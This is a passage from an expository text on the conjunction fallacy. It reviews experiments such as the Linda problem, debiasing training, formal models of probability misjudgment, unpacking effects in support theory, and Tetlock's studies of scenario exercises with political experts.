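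Charness and colleagues emphasise that a third person seemed to help more than a second. They suggest that whoever finds the answer is more likely to convince at least one of two partners, and that the last member may then go along with the majority. But the 26% for unpaid threes comes from only 13 groups. Students who had talked to each other did not answer independently, so it is safer to count each group once. Counted that way, unpaid threes still did clearly better than people alone, but their advantage over unpaid pairs could be due to chance.

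From these results, Charness and colleagues conclude that the conjunction fallacy is "a psychological phenomenon of little consequence for economic analysis". They argue that people usually consult others before changing jobs, buying a house or investing, and know that these choices have consequences. An experiment in which people answer alone and gain nothing from being right is therefore a poor guide to such decisions.

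This is a good reason not to apply the original 85% error rate to economic life, but the conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The students compared two short statements, one of which visibly contained the other, and the paid students knew there was a correct answer. An investor reading a company's five-year plan has neither advantage. The investor's friends and colleagues may have read the same plan, in which case they aren't considering the broader outcome either.

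### Courses in statistics

Tversky and Kahneman gave the two statements about Linda to 64 graduate students in the social sciences at Berkeley and Stanford, all of whom had taken several statistics courses. The students rated the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, and 36% gave the conjunction the higher rating, compared with 82% of undergraduates without statistical training who used the same scale. The graduate students' average ratings were in the right order, at 3.8 for "bank teller" and 3.5 for the conjunction.

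The courses probably helped less than the comparison suggests, because the graduate students were older, attended different universities and may have been better at such problems before they studied statistics. The doctoral students in the main study had even more training, yet 85% of them broke the rule when the two statements appeared in a list of eight.

The difference makes sense if people need both to know the conjunction rule and to notice that it applies. Statistics courses teach the rule. Untrained participants noticed the overlap between the two statements but did not treat it as decisive. Tversky and Kahneman compare them to a young child who sees water poured from a short glass into a tall one. The child expects the amount to stay the same but still trusts the impression that the tall glass holds more. Training helps people see that the rule should override the impression, but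 a doctoral student who misses the overlap in a longer list has no reason to think of the rule.

Lawson and colleagues suggest that slow thinking might help people check their first impression of Linda if they can recall the conjunction rule. Otherwise, they may only apply the wrong method more carefully.

### Explaining the rule

Psychologists have also taught the rule directly. In *Suppressing natural heuristics by formal instruction*, Agnoli and Krantz (1989) discussed how learning another strategy can suppress such intuitive judgments. In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) tested a short explanation by randomly assigning 100 people recruited online to a training group or a control group.

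One problem described Emery, who is 30, has studied robotics and likes AI. Participants had to choose the most probable of four statements: that he was a cashier, an international pop singer, a cashier and a cheerleader, or a cashier and a computer hacker. Most chose the cashier who was also a hacker. After a first set of such problems, everyone worked through three more. After each of these, the training group read an explanation that some cashiers are hackers and others are not, so cashiers who are hackers are only a subgroup of all cashiers.

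Both groups then answered problems about new people with new jobs and interests. The share of correct answers rose from 5% to 63% in the training group and from 10% to 14% in the control group. Participants also gave a quick first answer to each problem, within five seconds and while trying to remember a pattern of crosses. Correct quick answers in the training group rose from 16% to 60%. Most of those who improved therefore no longer needed time to correct a wrong first impression. The benefit remained when Boissin and colleagues retested people after two months.

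About 35% of the training group still got most problems wrong after the training. *Boosting debiasing*, a later study of repeated training, notes that a single session typically leaves a sizeable group of people biased. The gain also did not carry over to other kinds of reasoning problem. In one of these, participants learned that a group contained 996 women and 4 men, then read about a randomly chosen member who studied engineering and liked loud music and beer. Training on conjunctions did not make them more likely to say that this person was a woman, which is unsurprising because the problem requires a different rule.

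A more useful test of the training would use conjunctions in a different form, such as a forecast that adds a cause to an outcome. The problems before and after the training all had two single statements and two that contained "and", so someone who had learned only to avoid statements with "and" would have done very well. Participants also did not have to explain their answers to these problems. The results show that people can learn to apply the rule quickly to new characters, but not that they would recognise a conjunction in a page of narrative.

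### A reader with only one scenario

Someone who reads a single detailed scenario has no statement of the outcome without the details to compare it with, and none of these remedies supplies one. A reader rewarded for accuracy may study the scenario more closely without considering the outcome on its own. Discussion could help if someone in the group asks how else the outcome might come about, but Charness and colleagues did not test this, because every group saw both statements.

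Training has the best chance of helping, because people can apply the rule in new situations. But knowing the rule does not seem to be enough. In Tversky and Kahneman's indirect tests, some doctoral students saw "bank teller" on their list and others saw "feminist bank teller". On average, they ranked the bank teller 4.3 and the feminist bank teller 3.1, where 1 is the most probable. The undergraduates' ranks were almost the same. Only 32 doctoral students took this test, but the results give no sign that advanced courses protected them. Training did not seem to protect the forecasters in Istanbul either, who also saw only one version each.

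After judging the chance of an earthquake in California that causes a deadly flood, a trained reader could also estimate the chance of a deadly flood from any cause, anywhere in North America, and deliberately compare the two. If the first estimate is higher, the reader must change at least one of them, and needs other evidence, such as how often deadly floods have happened in the past, to decide which.

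## Models of why people break the rule

Tversky and Kahneman attributed violations of the conjunction rule to representativeness, which Gigerenzer thought too vague to predict when the error would occur. Other researchers have since proposed models with explicit formulas. In some, people combine the probabilities of the individual statements incorrectly, and in others they reason correctly from unreliable memories. In another, people judge how strongly the evidence supports a statement instead of how probable it is. Which model is right matters for scenarios because the models differ on which details make a story more convincing.

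### Averaging the constituents

Someone who thinks that Linda is probably a feminist and probably not a bank teller might settle on a figure in between for the two together. Nilsson, Winman and colleagues (2009), in *Linda is not a bearded lady*, propose that people generally estimate conjunctions this way, giving more weight to the less likely constituent:

estimate of P(A and B) = w × P(A) + (1 − w) × P(B)

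Here A is the less likely constituent, and w is a weight between 0.5 and 1. For the two boxes with 50% and 80% black marbles, a weight of 0.8 gives 56%. The correct answer is 40%, and 56% breaks the conjunction rule because it is higher than 50%. An average of two different numbers is always above the smaller one unless that number gets all the weight. If people average, they will therefore normally commit the fallacy, avoiding it only when random error lowers their answer enough.

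Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) argue that people average because they have limited mental capacity and take in information one piece at a time. Adjusting an estimate as each piece arrives is easier than multiplying. Averaging can also work quite well when people know the constituents' probabilities only roughly. Sundh and Denrell note in *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates* that a weighted average then correlates better with the conjunction's true probability than the product does. A high correlation means that the estimates put conjunctions in roughly the right order, even if every estimate is too high.

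The marble experiment by Nilsson and colleagues showed this pattern. As participants saw more draws from the boxes, the correlation between their estimates and the true probabilities rose from .41 to .62, but they still overestimated by about as much. Averaging predicted most participants' answers better than multiplication did. In a second experiment, the researchers gave participants memory aids for the single-box probabilities. The overestimates shrank, and multiplication predicted the answers better than it had without the aids.

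In the replication of the Linda problem by Chandrashekar and colleagues, participants estimated on average that 58.4 of 100 women like Linda were feminists and 9.9 were bank tellers. A weighted average with 0.8 on the smaller figure gives 0.8 × 9.9 + 0.2 × 58.4 = 19.6, close to the 18.8 that another group estimated for "bank tellers and feminists". Multiplying the two proportions, which assumes that they are independent, gives only 5.8 of 100.

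This success is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the model does not fix the weight in advance. Any answer between 9.9 and 34 would have matched some permitted weight. For the clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists", the best-fitting weight is 0.80 in the replication but 0.53, 0.98 and 0.75 in the three experiments of 2001.

No permitted weight makes averaging fit the replication's results for James. Participants estimated that 36.2 of 100 people like him were artists and 18.4 were Republicans, so giving the lower estimate the same weight of 0.8 produces an average of about 22. Their actual estimate for "Republicans and artists" was 15.2, below both constituents. In 1983, people likewise rated "bored by music and play jazz" as less likely for Bill than either part. People evidently consider whether the two parts go together, which averaging leaves out.

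The averaging model has the opposite problem with double fallacies, such as those about Peter the runner, in which people judge a conjunction more probable than either of its constituents. An average can't be higher than both of the values it combines. Random error could push some answers above both, but mainly when the constituents are about equally probable.

Less random error should mean fewer violations if the error causes them, but more if people average, because fewer answers will then fall below the smaller constituent by accident. Four experiments by Nilsson, Winman and colleagues generally supported their model's predictions. But Costello and Watts point out that averaging with random error should produce a violation rate of at least 50% for every pair of events, since errors are as likely to raise an answer as to lower it. Fisk and Pidgeon found rates of up to 85% when one constituent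 was likely and the other unlikely, but as low as 10% when both were unlikely.

### Correct reasoning from noisy memories

In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) assume the opposite, that people follow probability theory but misread some of their memories. In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event by counting the remembered episodes that include it. The person has a small chance, d, of misreading each episode, either counting one that does not include the event or missing one that does.

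Suppose that it rained on 10 of 100 remembered days and that d is 10%. The person correctly counts 9 of the 10 rainy days, but also mistakes 9 of the 90 dry days for rainy ones. The estimate is therefore 18%. In general, if P is the probability the person would give without any misreading, the expected estimate is

(1 − 2d) × P + d

When an event is rare, there are many more episodes to count wrongly as examples of it than to miss. Random mistakes therefore make estimates of rare events too high on average. The reverse is true of very common events, so estimates of them are too low.

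The same formula applies to a conjunction, so its expected estimate is never higher than the one for either of its parts. Violations come from random variation in individual answers, so they are most common when the two expected estimates are close. Suppose 10% of men have had a heart attack, and 8% have had one and are over 55. With d at 10%, the expected estimates are 18% and 16.4%, close enough for a little random variation to reverse their order. If the two facts are about unrelated men and 30% of men are over 55, the probability of the conjunction is only 3%, and its expected estimate is 12.4%. This explains why violations became less frequent when Tversky and Kahneman divided the facts between Mr. F. and Mr. G.

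Costello and Watts found stronger evidence in a combination of estimates whose biases should cancel. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is always zero. Suppose the four probabilities are 30%, 50%, 20% and 60%. With d at 10%, the expected estimates are 34%, 50%, 26% and 58%. Three of these are wrong, but they still combine to zero. In two experiments, people's estimates also combined to very close to zero on average. Costello and Watts argue that people who relied on rules of thumb would have no reason to make errors that cancelled. Averaging would also give zero, though, if people give more weight to the more likely event when they judge "A or B".

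The British intelligence analysts' answers fit the pattern that the noise model predicts. In this model, when categories cover every possibility without overlapping, the expected estimates for two categories add up to 100%, and each further category adds d to the total. The analysts' estimates for "friendly" and "hostile" added up to 98%, and those for the four tribes to 154%. For the model to produce a total of 154%, d would have to be 27%, which is a high rate of misreading for people who had just received the relevant figures. Support theory explains the same totals without any misreading.

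The main difficulty for the noise model is that random variation alone cannot produce violation rates above 50%, and Tversky and Kahneman found a rate of 85% for Linda. As early as 1983, they rejected this type of explanation, writing that the evidence did not support a "truth plus error" model, in which people have coherent beliefs beneath their mistakes.

Costello and Watts therefore extended the model by allowing a higher chance of misreading for conjunctions, which are more complex than single events. More misreading pulls an estimate towards 50%, so it raises the estimate for an unlikely conjunction and can lift it above the estimate for its constituent. They show that this version can explain the whole range of violation rates. However, the biases no longer cancel exactly. If the chance of misreading is 15% for "and" and "or" statements, the sum in the example above becomes −2 percentage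 points instead of zero.

The extra misreading also has to be substantial to reproduce the Linda results. If d is 5% for "bank tellers", it must be at least 15% for "bank tellers and feminists" to produce an average of 18.8. The table shows the results of using these two values for both stories in the replication, with the constituents assumed to be independent, alongside the results of averaging and multiplication.

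| Estimate out of 100 for the conjunction | Linda | James |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' average | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| Multiplication | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Averaging, with a weight of 0.8 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Noise, with misreading of 5% and 15% | 17.2 | 18.6 |

The settings used for the averaging and noise models suit the Linda problem, so the James problem is a fairer test. The noise model comes closer than the averaging model to participants' answers on the James problem, but it still puts Republican artists slightly above Republicans, whereas participants did not.

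Double fallacies, in which the conjunction is rated more likely than both of its parts, are also a problem for explanations based on random error. If the errors in the three estimates are independent and similar in size, the conjunction can come out highest in at most a third of cases, even when all three events are equally probable. For Peter the runner, it came out highest in 48% of cases. If people misread conjunctions more often than single events, the limit could rise above a third, but only when the conjunction is unlikely.

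### A few mental samples

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2018) propose that people estimate probabilities by bringing a few examples to mind and counting how many include the event. Small samples tend to give extreme answers. Someone who imagines eight women like Linda, none of them a bank teller, would have to conclude that the probability is zero. In their model, the Bayesian sampler, people guard against this by combining the sample with a prior, a general expectation that they hold before considering any examples. The estimate is

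(S + b) / (N + 2b)

where N is the number of examples, S is the number that include the event, and b is the strength of the prior. With b at 1, people answer as if they had thought of one extra example with the event and one without it. Zero out of eight then becomes 1/10, or 10%.

On average, this formula gives the same result as the noise model, with b / (N + 2b) in place of d. But in the noise model the bias is a by-product of faulty memory, whereas in the sampler it comes from a sensible correction. The correction makes estimates from small samples more accurate overall, though it can also make estimates of related events contradict each other.

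The sampler can explain the Linda problem only if people use fewer examples for a conjunction than for a single event, perhaps because feminist bank tellers are harder to imagine. If someone thinks of only four examples and none is a feminist bank teller, the estimate is 1/6, or about 17%. That is higher than the 10% for "bank teller", although the person imagined no examples of either. Like the noise model, the sampler can therefore produce the fallacy even when the added detail isn't attractive.

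The original noise model predicts the same spread of estimates for every event, while the sampler predicts the widest spread for events with a probability near 50% and a narrower one for very likely and very unlikely events. The models also make different predictions about conditional probabilities, and in two experiments Zhu, Sanborn and Chater found that the sampler matched people's average estimates better. Which model better matched the spread of individual answers depended on how many examples the researchers assumed people use.

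### Quantum probability

Some psychologists use the mathematics of quantum mechanics to model judgments that seem to break the ordinary laws of probability. Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues developed the best-known model of this kind for the conjunction fallacy. They borrow a way of calculating probabilities in which answering one question changes a person's state of mind before the next, but they do not claim that the brain is a quantum device.

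In the simplest version, an arrow represents the person's state of mind, and each possible answer has a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer's direction, so it is 100% at 0° and zero at 90°. Once the person accepts an answer, the arrow turns to point in that answer's direction.

Suppose that after reading about Linda, a person's state of mind is at 0°, "feminist" is at 30° and "bank teller" is at 80°. The probabilities are then:

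- feminist: cos² 30° = 0.75
- bank teller: cos² 80° = 0.03
- feminist, then bank teller: cos² 30° × cos² 50° = 0.31

In this model, people evaluate the likelier constituent of a conjunction first. Accepting that Linda is a feminist turns the arrow to 30°, which is only 50° from "bank teller". This makes "bank teller" easier to accept, so the conjunction comes out ten times as probable as "bank teller" alone. However, the conjunction cannot be more probable than "feminist", at 0.75, because the model multiplies 0.75 by a number no greater than one. Like averaging, the model therefore fails to explain double fallacies.

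The quantum model makes distinctive predictions about the order of questions. In this example, 3% of people would say that Linda is a bank teller if asked that first, but 46% would say so after answering whether she is a feminist. The share who give the same answer to both questions, two yeses or two noes, should still be the same in either order, at 41%. Researchers call this prediction the QQ equality.

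The simplest version also requires someone who has just accepted "feminist" to be exactly as likely to accept "bank teller" as someone who has just accepted "bank teller" is to accept "feminist". This seems implausible for Linda, since a person could easily think that she would still be a feminist if she worked in a bank, but that few feminists work in banks. More complex versions with extra dimensions drop this requirement, but they still require the order effect and the QQ equality.

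Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2018) tested all three predictions in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*. They asked people separate yes-or-no questions in one order or the other, using the Linda, Bill and Mr. F. problems and a fourth. Some participants answered on paper and others on computers, with or without payment. The results conflicted with the models' predictions, and the researchers concluded that this explanation of the fallacy fails. The test is demanding because the models had not been built around these data. A defender could reply that people may not judge a conjunction the way they answer two explicit questions, but the models themselves propose that people judge a conjunction by answering one question after the other.

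Some supporters of the quantum approach acknowledge problems with it. In *First steps to a constructor theory of cognition*, Franco (2019) accepts that experiments have contradicted the matching conditional probabilities. He also repeats the criticism that the models use the same mathematics for one person's judgment of how probable a statement is and for the number of people who say yes to it. In *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition*, Blutner and beim Graben (2014) warn that researchers can adjust the models' extra parameters to fit the data without explaining anything. In the example above, nothing in Linda's description requires "bank teller" to be at 80°.

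*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (Tull and Ozawa, 2026) also weakens the claim that explaining the fallacy requires quantum models. It shows mathematically that standard Bayesian models cannot reproduce the fallacy if answering a question leaves the person's state of mind unchanged. But if answering can change that state, an ordinary probability model can reproduce essentially any set of answers to questions asked in sequence. This flexibility does not count in favor of ordinary models, because a model that can fit any result does not predict which one will occur. Ruling out ordinary models would require evidence from decisions that people make jointly instead of one after another.

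### Support instead of probability

The idea that physicians mistake evidential impact for probability can also explain the Linda problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 bank tellers, 100 were feminists, and Linda's description fitted 10 of the feminists and 9 of the others. Suppose these tellers belong to a population of 100,000 women, 2,000 of whom fit the description.

| | Before the description | After the description |
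|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 1% | 0.95% |
| Feminist bank teller | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The description makes "feminist bank teller" five times as probable and "bank teller" slightly less probable, but "bank teller" remains the likelier of the two. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, propose that people commit the fallacy because they respond to the change. Philosophers call this change confirmation: evidence e confirms a hypothesis h if P(h given e) is higher than P(h). There are several ways to measure how strongly it does so, and the explanation does not depend on which one is used. A common measure is the logarithm of

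P(e given h) / P(e given not h)

which is zero when the evidence makes no difference. In the heart-attack problem, where there is almost no description, one constituent supports the other, because a man who has had a heart attack is more likely to be over 55.

This measure also helps answer Gigerenzer's complaint that representativeness is too vague. According to the book chapter *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, Tenenbaum and Griffiths proposed the same formula in 2001 to define how representative evidence is of a hypothesis. Confirmation can therefore be seen as a more exact version of Tversky and Kahneman's explanation.

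Details that the evidence supports are usually also probable, so most problems cannot show which of the two matters. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) wrote problems that separate them. In one, participants learned that O. had a degree in violin performance and chose the most probable of three statements:

- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

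In a hypothetical group of 10,000 expert mountaineers, 100 have violin degrees. Half of those 100 give music lessons, compared with 1% of the others, and 90% of each group own umbrellas. A mountaineer with a violin degree is therefore more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons. But violin degrees are 66 times as common among those who give lessons as among those who don't, while they are equally common among people with and without umbrellas. The degree is thus strong evidence that a mountaineer gives music lessons and no evidence that they own an umbrella.

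Most participants agreed that the umbrella was more probable and the music lessons better supported, yet 83% of the incorrect answers named the mountaineer who gives music lessons. Both averaging and the noise model predict more errors for the umbrella, averaging because the umbrella is the likelier detail, and the noise model because the conjunction that includes it is closer in probability to "mountaineer" alone. A question about a Swiss person had a similar result. Of the incorrect answers, 79% added that the person could ski and 21% that the person had a driving licence. Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality*, accept part of Costello and Watts's account of judgment but argue that experiments contradict its explanation of the conjunction fallacy.

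These percentages cover only the incorrect answers, so they show which conjunction people wrongly chose, not how many people made the error. Participants may also have dismissed the umbrella because people wouldn't normally mention it in such a description. That objection is weaker for the driving licence, which is an ordinary thing to mention about someone.

Other experiments suggest that support cannot be the only cause. Costello and Watts describe a study in which Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen asked about the eyes and hair colour of aliens on imaginary planets. Participants had no information connecting the two features, yet the fallacy was just as common as in problems like Linda's when the constituents had the same probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's 29% violation rate for two unrelated men also needs another explanation. Noise or averaging may therefore produce some violations for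 any suitable pair of probabilities, while support determines which of several added details is most tempting.

Independent evidence indicates that people judge support more reliably than probability. In a 2016 study that the chapter describes, researchers asked 200 students at University College London whether they could ski, liked cigars and so on, to find the true probability of each answer for male and female students. Other students then judged how probable each characteristic was in a man or a woman, and how much knowing the person's sex made that characteristic more or less credible. They did this again 7 to 10 days later. Their judgments of support were more accurate and consistent than their judgments of probability, and predicted the direction of their errors about probability.

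The confirmation model explains why "feminist bank teller" appeals more than "bank teller", but not how large the error should be, so it cannot predict an average estimate of 18.8, as the other models can try to do. However, it is the only one of the five that readily accounts for double fallacies, since evidence can support a combination more strongly than it supports either part.

### What the models predict for a long causal scenario

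Most of these experiments used conjunctions of two events, so applying the models to a long scenario extends them well beyond the evidence. The models' predictions still differ enough to be worth comparing.

If readers average the probabilities of the steps, length alone does not make a scenario seem less likely. Each step in the grain example had an 80% probability given the earlier ones, so the average is 80% however many steps there are. The true probability of the whole scenario is 33% after five steps and about 1% after twenty. Adding a step more likely than the others would raise the readers' estimate, while a single implausible step would lower it.

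With noisy memories, the estimate falls as the scenario gets longer, but it cannot fall below d. If d is 10%, the expected estimate is 36% for the five steps, which is slightly too high, and 11% for twenty, which is ten times the true probability. On average, a detailed scenario would seem more probable than its outcome alone only if its complexity caused more misreading and the outcome was itself unlikely. The Bayesian sampler gives the same figures, but the error comes from small samples instead of misreading.

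Neither model fits the Istanbul forecasters well, because their typical estimate for a suspension of diplomatic relations was 0.14%. With d at 10%, even an impossible event would receive an average estimate of 10%. A sampler with b at 1 would need about 700 mental examples to reach 0.14%, far more than the few that the model assumes. These models may describe people's judgments of familiar events better than experts' forecasts of rare ones.

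In the quantum model, a story is more persuasive when it moves gradually. An outcome 80° from the reader's state of mind has a probability of 3% when judged directly. If the story reaches it through three evenly spaced events, each step is only 20°, and the probability of the whole sequence is 61%. With seven events, it is 78%. The failed tests are a good reason not to rely on these numbers, but the calculation shows how, in a model like this, small steps could make a surprising ending more believable.

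If people respond to confirmation, the connections between steps matter more than their number or individual probabilities. Suppose a scenario begins with the price of bread doubling. That supports the claim that crowds will fill the capital, so adding the crowds should make the scenario more convincing, even if protests on that scale are unlikely. Adding that the capital's schools will open that month should do little, although it is almost certain. If people average probabilities instead, adding the schools should make the scenario more convincing and adding the crowds should make it less so. Researchers could test the two models by showing one addition to some readers and the other to the rest.

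## What imagining and subdividing the future does to forecasts

In the experiments described so far, participants judged statements that someone else had written. People who write their own scenarios must also invent the events, picture them and explain how one leads to the next. Doing this can make an outcome seem more likely even when it uncovers no new evidence.

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

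Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

Earlier studies had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, and researchers thought this was because people work out causes for it. Carroll suspected that picturing the event was enough. The results supported this, as students who also had to explain the victory made much the same predictions as those who only imagined it. People often judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. This shortcut probably contributed to the error about seven-letter words. When Tversky and Kahneman gave students a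 minute to list such words, the students thought of 6.4 ending in "ing" on average but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter.

Imagining can also affect what people expect for themselves. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and afterwards they believed more strongly that the event could happen to them. In the same research, householders who had imagined themselves enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe than those who had only heard about its advantages. Imagining the purchase made it more likely, so a higher estimate is partly justified there, but imagining an election result doesn't make that result more likely.

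Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) review evidence that merely naming a possible outcome makes people think it is more likely, and that the effect is especially strong when they have to imagine or explain the outcome.

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, argues that people who explain or imagine an outcome temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for what they know. They then see the problem in terms of that outcome, interpret evidence in its favour and look for more evidence that supports it. As a result, they become more confident in the outcome and give less weight to other reasonable possibilities. A scenario writer makes this kind of assumption at every step, since each event has to follow from the ones before it.

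The effect does not always occur. In Carroll's second experiment, students who imagined a good season for their university's football team were more likely to predict an invitation to a major post-season match, but they did not predict a better regular-season record.

Imagining an outcome can even make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. Psychologists at Arizona State University told students about an invented disease, giving some of them symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others harder ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease as a result, while those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought it less likely. They seem to have treated the difficulty of imagining the disease as a sign that it was improbable. Readers could similarly underestimate the chance of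 a future unlike anything they have seen, because no one can describe it vividly.

Thinking about another outcome can also weaken the effect. Hirt and Markman (1995) found that people who had explained one outcome were less biased towards it if they then explained another, provided that the second was plausible. This fits Koehler's account, because explaining the second outcome requires people to stop assuming that the first is true.

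### How dividing an event raises its probability

Forecasters often divide a broad event into more specific ones before estimating its probability. Psychologists call this unpacking, and support theory (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) predicts that it will change the estimate. According to the theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities, even though probability theory allows the event only one.

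The theory gives each description a level of support, which is the strength of the reasons a person sees for it. When someone compares a description A with its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. Suppose a forecaster's support is 20 for "the government will fall within two years" and 60 for "the government will survive". The judged probability of a fall is 20/80, or 25%. Now suppose someone replaces the first description with "the government will fall through a coup, a lost election or in some other way". This covers exactly the same events, but it may remind the forecaster of routes she had forgotten or make familiar ones more prominent. If the support rises to 30, the judged probability becomes 30/90, or 33%.

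Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If a list of ways the government could survive raises the support for survival from 60 to 80, the probability of a fall drops from 25% to 20%. Someone who chooses which side to describe in detail can therefore move the estimate in either direction without adding any facts.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. They told each physician about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack and asked for the probability of one of four outcomes, chosen at random. Exactly one of the four outcomes had to occur.

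| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this stay in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

The correct total is 100%, so the four groups together assigned 64 percentage points too much. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the excess to attention, with each physician giving too much weight to the outcome they were asked about and too little to the others. Forgetting the other outcomes is a poor explanation, because any physician knows that a patient might live for five years.

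The researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the chance that the patient would survive his stay in hospital, and the others estimated the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. If people simply overestimated whatever they had to judge, the total should have been more than 100%. When there are only two possibilities, naming one brings the other to mind just as clearly, so neither gains an advantage. The comparison would be stronger if the same kind of participant had answered both versions, but support theory had predicted both results.

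Another possible explanation is that people take a question about a particular outcome as a hint that it is a serious possibility. The physicians in Tel Aviv had less reason to infer this, because they knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes.

Forgetting probably did play a part when 59 hospital doctors at Stanford considered the case of a young actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, but those with the long list gave the conditions it covered a total of 69%. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

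In another case, a longer list of possible diagnoses changed what students recommended. They read about a chronically ill woman with a fever and a headache. When the text named sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did, although both versions described the same patient.

*Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) describes searches for people missing in the wilderness, where neglecting unnamed possibilities could lead to a death. Police planners assign probabilities to the parts of the search area and to the possibility that the person is outside it. Support theory predicts that planners will give that last possibility too little weight unless they think through the ways the person could have left the area.

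Unpacking does not always raise the total. Hadjichristidis and colleagues (1999) found that people gave "death from a natural cause" a higher probability than a description that listed some unlikely natural causes and added any others. The unlikely examples evidently drew attention away from the common causes. The increase from unpacking is smaller when people estimate frequencies, according to Tversky and Koehler, and larger when the evidence fits several of the possibilities, as general background about a country's economy or politics often does.

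### Alternative routes and added requirements

Unpacking and the conjunction fallacy both involve extra detail. Unpacking lists alternative ways an outcome could happen, any one of which is enough, whereas a detailed scenario adds requirements that must all be met.

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the rule for alternatives with a man who sits next to you on a plane. The probability that he is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed, so if those are 25% and 15%, it must be 40%. Someone can break this rule without committing the conjunction fallacy, as with the intelligence analysts' four tribes. They would commit the fallacy if they thought the man was more likely to be divorced and moving abroad for a new job than to be unmarried.

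When a list of possible routes to an event raises a forecaster's estimate, the new estimate may be better, because the list may include routes the forecaster had overlooked. But if the estimate rises because requirements were added, it contradicts the earlier one. The Istanbul question about Poland combined both kinds of detail, because it named a route to a diplomatic break and also required events to follow that route.

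When people write several scenarios for the same question, they unpack the future into alternatives, each of which is a conjunction of many steps. Unpacking could make the total of the scenarios' probabilities too high by drawing attention to each alternative in turn, and the detailed steps could raise it further by making each alternative more convincing than it should be.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

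The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reports on about 20 years of their forecasts. He sorted the experts by how they thought, into what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs apply one big theory to everything, while foxes combine several ideas and look for flaws in their own thinking. The foxes forecast more accurately than the hedgehogs.

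Consultants who sell scenario exercises say that imagining a wide range of futures makes people less overconfident. If so, the exercises should especially help hedgehogs, by making them think more like foxes. Tetlock had experts work through many possible futures in two exercises, one on a break-up of Canada and the other on the Japanese economy. He compared the probabilities they gave before and after.

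The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open* (Bet On It; first published by Econlib, 2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely, and the average total for Canada was 158%. Scaling that total back to 100% would reduce a 40% estimate to about 25%.

The exercise had more effect on some people and some outcomes than on others. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, it raised estimates more:

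- among specialists in the subject than among educated people from other fields
- among foxes than among hedgehogs
- for scenarios in which things changed than for those in which they stayed the same

More detailed scenarios also made the error worse. Specialists may be more susceptible because they know enough to add convincing details to a story. Hedgehogs were somewhat protected because they dismissed futures that their theory ruled out.

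The foxes' weakness here is closely related to their strength, which is a willingness to revise their beliefs. After a forecast failed, foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribes, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. This willingness helps when something has actually happened, but in the scenario exercise the foxes revised their beliefs in response to stories they had just imagined.

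When Tetlock pointed out the contradiction, hedgehogs tended to return to their original probabilities. Foxes tended to keep the relative probabilities from the exercise and scale them to add up to 1. Either method removes the contradiction, so the choice between them depends on which set of forecasts was more accurate.

There is less evidence about how the exercises affected accuracy. Caplan reports that they raised people's probabilities for events that did not happen. LeCompte calls the evidence of harm limited, though it suggests that foxes' accuracy suffered most. Two topics are too few to establish a general rule, and the Canadian case was close. In a 1995 referendum, Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by little more than one percentage point. If they had voted the other way, the experts who had raised their estimates of a break-up might have looked perceptive. Their probabilities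 would still have been wrong, because they added up to far more than 100%.

Scenarios about the past had a clearer benefit. People tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, and imagining how events could have gone differently partly corrected these memories. But when experts imagined alternative histories, the probabilities they assigned again added up to well over 100%, especially among foxes.

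### The dispute over scenario planning

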